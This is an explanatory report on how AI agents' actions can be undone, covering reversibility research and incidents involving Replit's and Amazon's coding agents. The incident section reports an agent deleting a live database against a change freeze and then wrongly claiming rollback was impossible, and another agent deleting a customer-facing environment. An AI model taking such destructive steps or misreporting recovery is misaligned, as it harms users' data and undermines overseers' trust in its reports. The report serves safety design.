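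Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers to see how often actions can be fully undone. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 31 as exactly restorable, 18 as possible to compensate for at a limited cost, 39 as hard to recover from and 115, or 57%, as irreversible. The ratings are drafts made with AI help. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, he agreed with only 75 ratings and thought most of the others were too optimistic. The 57% is far above the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic found to be irreversible, partly because it counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it.

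Many actions can be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services state the terms for undoing each action, including any deadline, when they confirm it. It notes that some services might reverse an action but not the payment. Until services provide these terms, the agent's log can include the deadline for free cancellation.

To keep a restore from erasing later work, Waghmare and Sufi also tried a merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one. If someone had later changed a separate paragraph, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept that person's. If both had changed the same line, a person had to decide what to keep.

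### Research on undo for agents

*Always-On Agents* reports that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it surveyed, and that even fewer systems could undo their effects on the outside world. Most recent designs therefore try to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the job has succeeded.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Their software makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a cancellation fee. It holds the email until all the bookings have gone through. If the flight fails, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

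An agent using *Atomix* completed 57% of 30 Sierra retail tasks without leaving stray effects, when each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Six other methods managed 0% to 7%, but returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the steps did about as well as *Atomix*, at 53%. Holding actions back showed an advantage in a separate email test, where *Atomix* released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This requires someone to have labelled the email tool as irreversible, and the software doesn't check whether a message is true.

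*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also checks the whole job before releasing anything. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message for a company chat. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key. *Cordon* stopped all 45 risky jobs in the test before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. It undid local changes in about four thousandths of a second, but it can't recall a message after releasing it.

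Undo can also make an agent more useful. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses agents that repair cloud services and reverse a repair if it makes matters worse. These agents solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier ones on two sets of tests. The tests compared whole systems, so undo may not account for all of the gain. *POLAR* (2026) is stricter and blocks an action unless it can find a good enough way to reverse it. This rule would suit file edits, but it would block almost all outgoing email.

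### Replit's deleted database and Amazon's cloud outage

An accident with a coding agent shows how much recovery matters. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, and SaaStr says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could still delete the data because the app used one database for both testing and live use, and the agent's access allowed deletion.

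The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the records permanently. Operators therefore need to check an agent's reports of failure as carefully as its reports of success.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company separated test databases from live ones, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, live databases now have seven days of history on the Core plan and 28 on the Pro and Teams plans, so customers can recover deleted data only if they notice the loss within that time. Replit says the ordinary rollback button leaves the live database unchanged, so a customer who has practised only with that button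 hasn't practised restoring live data.

The second accident happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Employees said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

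Amazon denies that AI was at fault. It blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to view their costs, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customer enquired about the interruption. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

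The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible and, according to the newspaper, the agent chose to do it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that a person would have. Whoever is to blame, someone reviewing an agent's access can prevent such a deletion by withholding the permission it requires.

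A faster stop would not have helped much in either case once the deletion was complete. Lemkin's loss stayed small because a usable copy existed. Amazon's loss depended on how long the service was down, and the same 13-hour outage would have done far more harm if customers had needed the service to take payments.

### After an incident

The first step is to stop the agent or the affected actuator, even if nobody yet knows the cause. Knight's attempt to repair its software while it was running shows the danger of waiting.

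Before restoring anything, someone should copy the logs, the agent's conversation, its settings and model version, and the current state of the affected records, because a restore can overwrite this evidence. The agent's explanation should be saved too, but it is weak evidence. For example, Replit's agent said it had panicked, which doesn't tell an engineer what to change.

The company should then tell the people affected, without waiting for a full investigation, because they may still be able to limit the loss. A supplier can hold a shipment, and the dentist can call patients back if the correction arrives by noon. The police had no such chance because of the two-month delay over the false tip. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the system the agent runs in responsible for reversing its effects, so a company that rents an agent should specify in the contract who will do this.

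Last, the company should limit what the actuator can do before reconnecting it, and look for the same weakness elsewhere. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a system kept using test data when trading began. It corrected that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did. If an agent has sent a false notice to 200 households, the manager should remove mass mailing from both the email tool and the webmail in the agent's browser. The agent can then go back to the draft stage.
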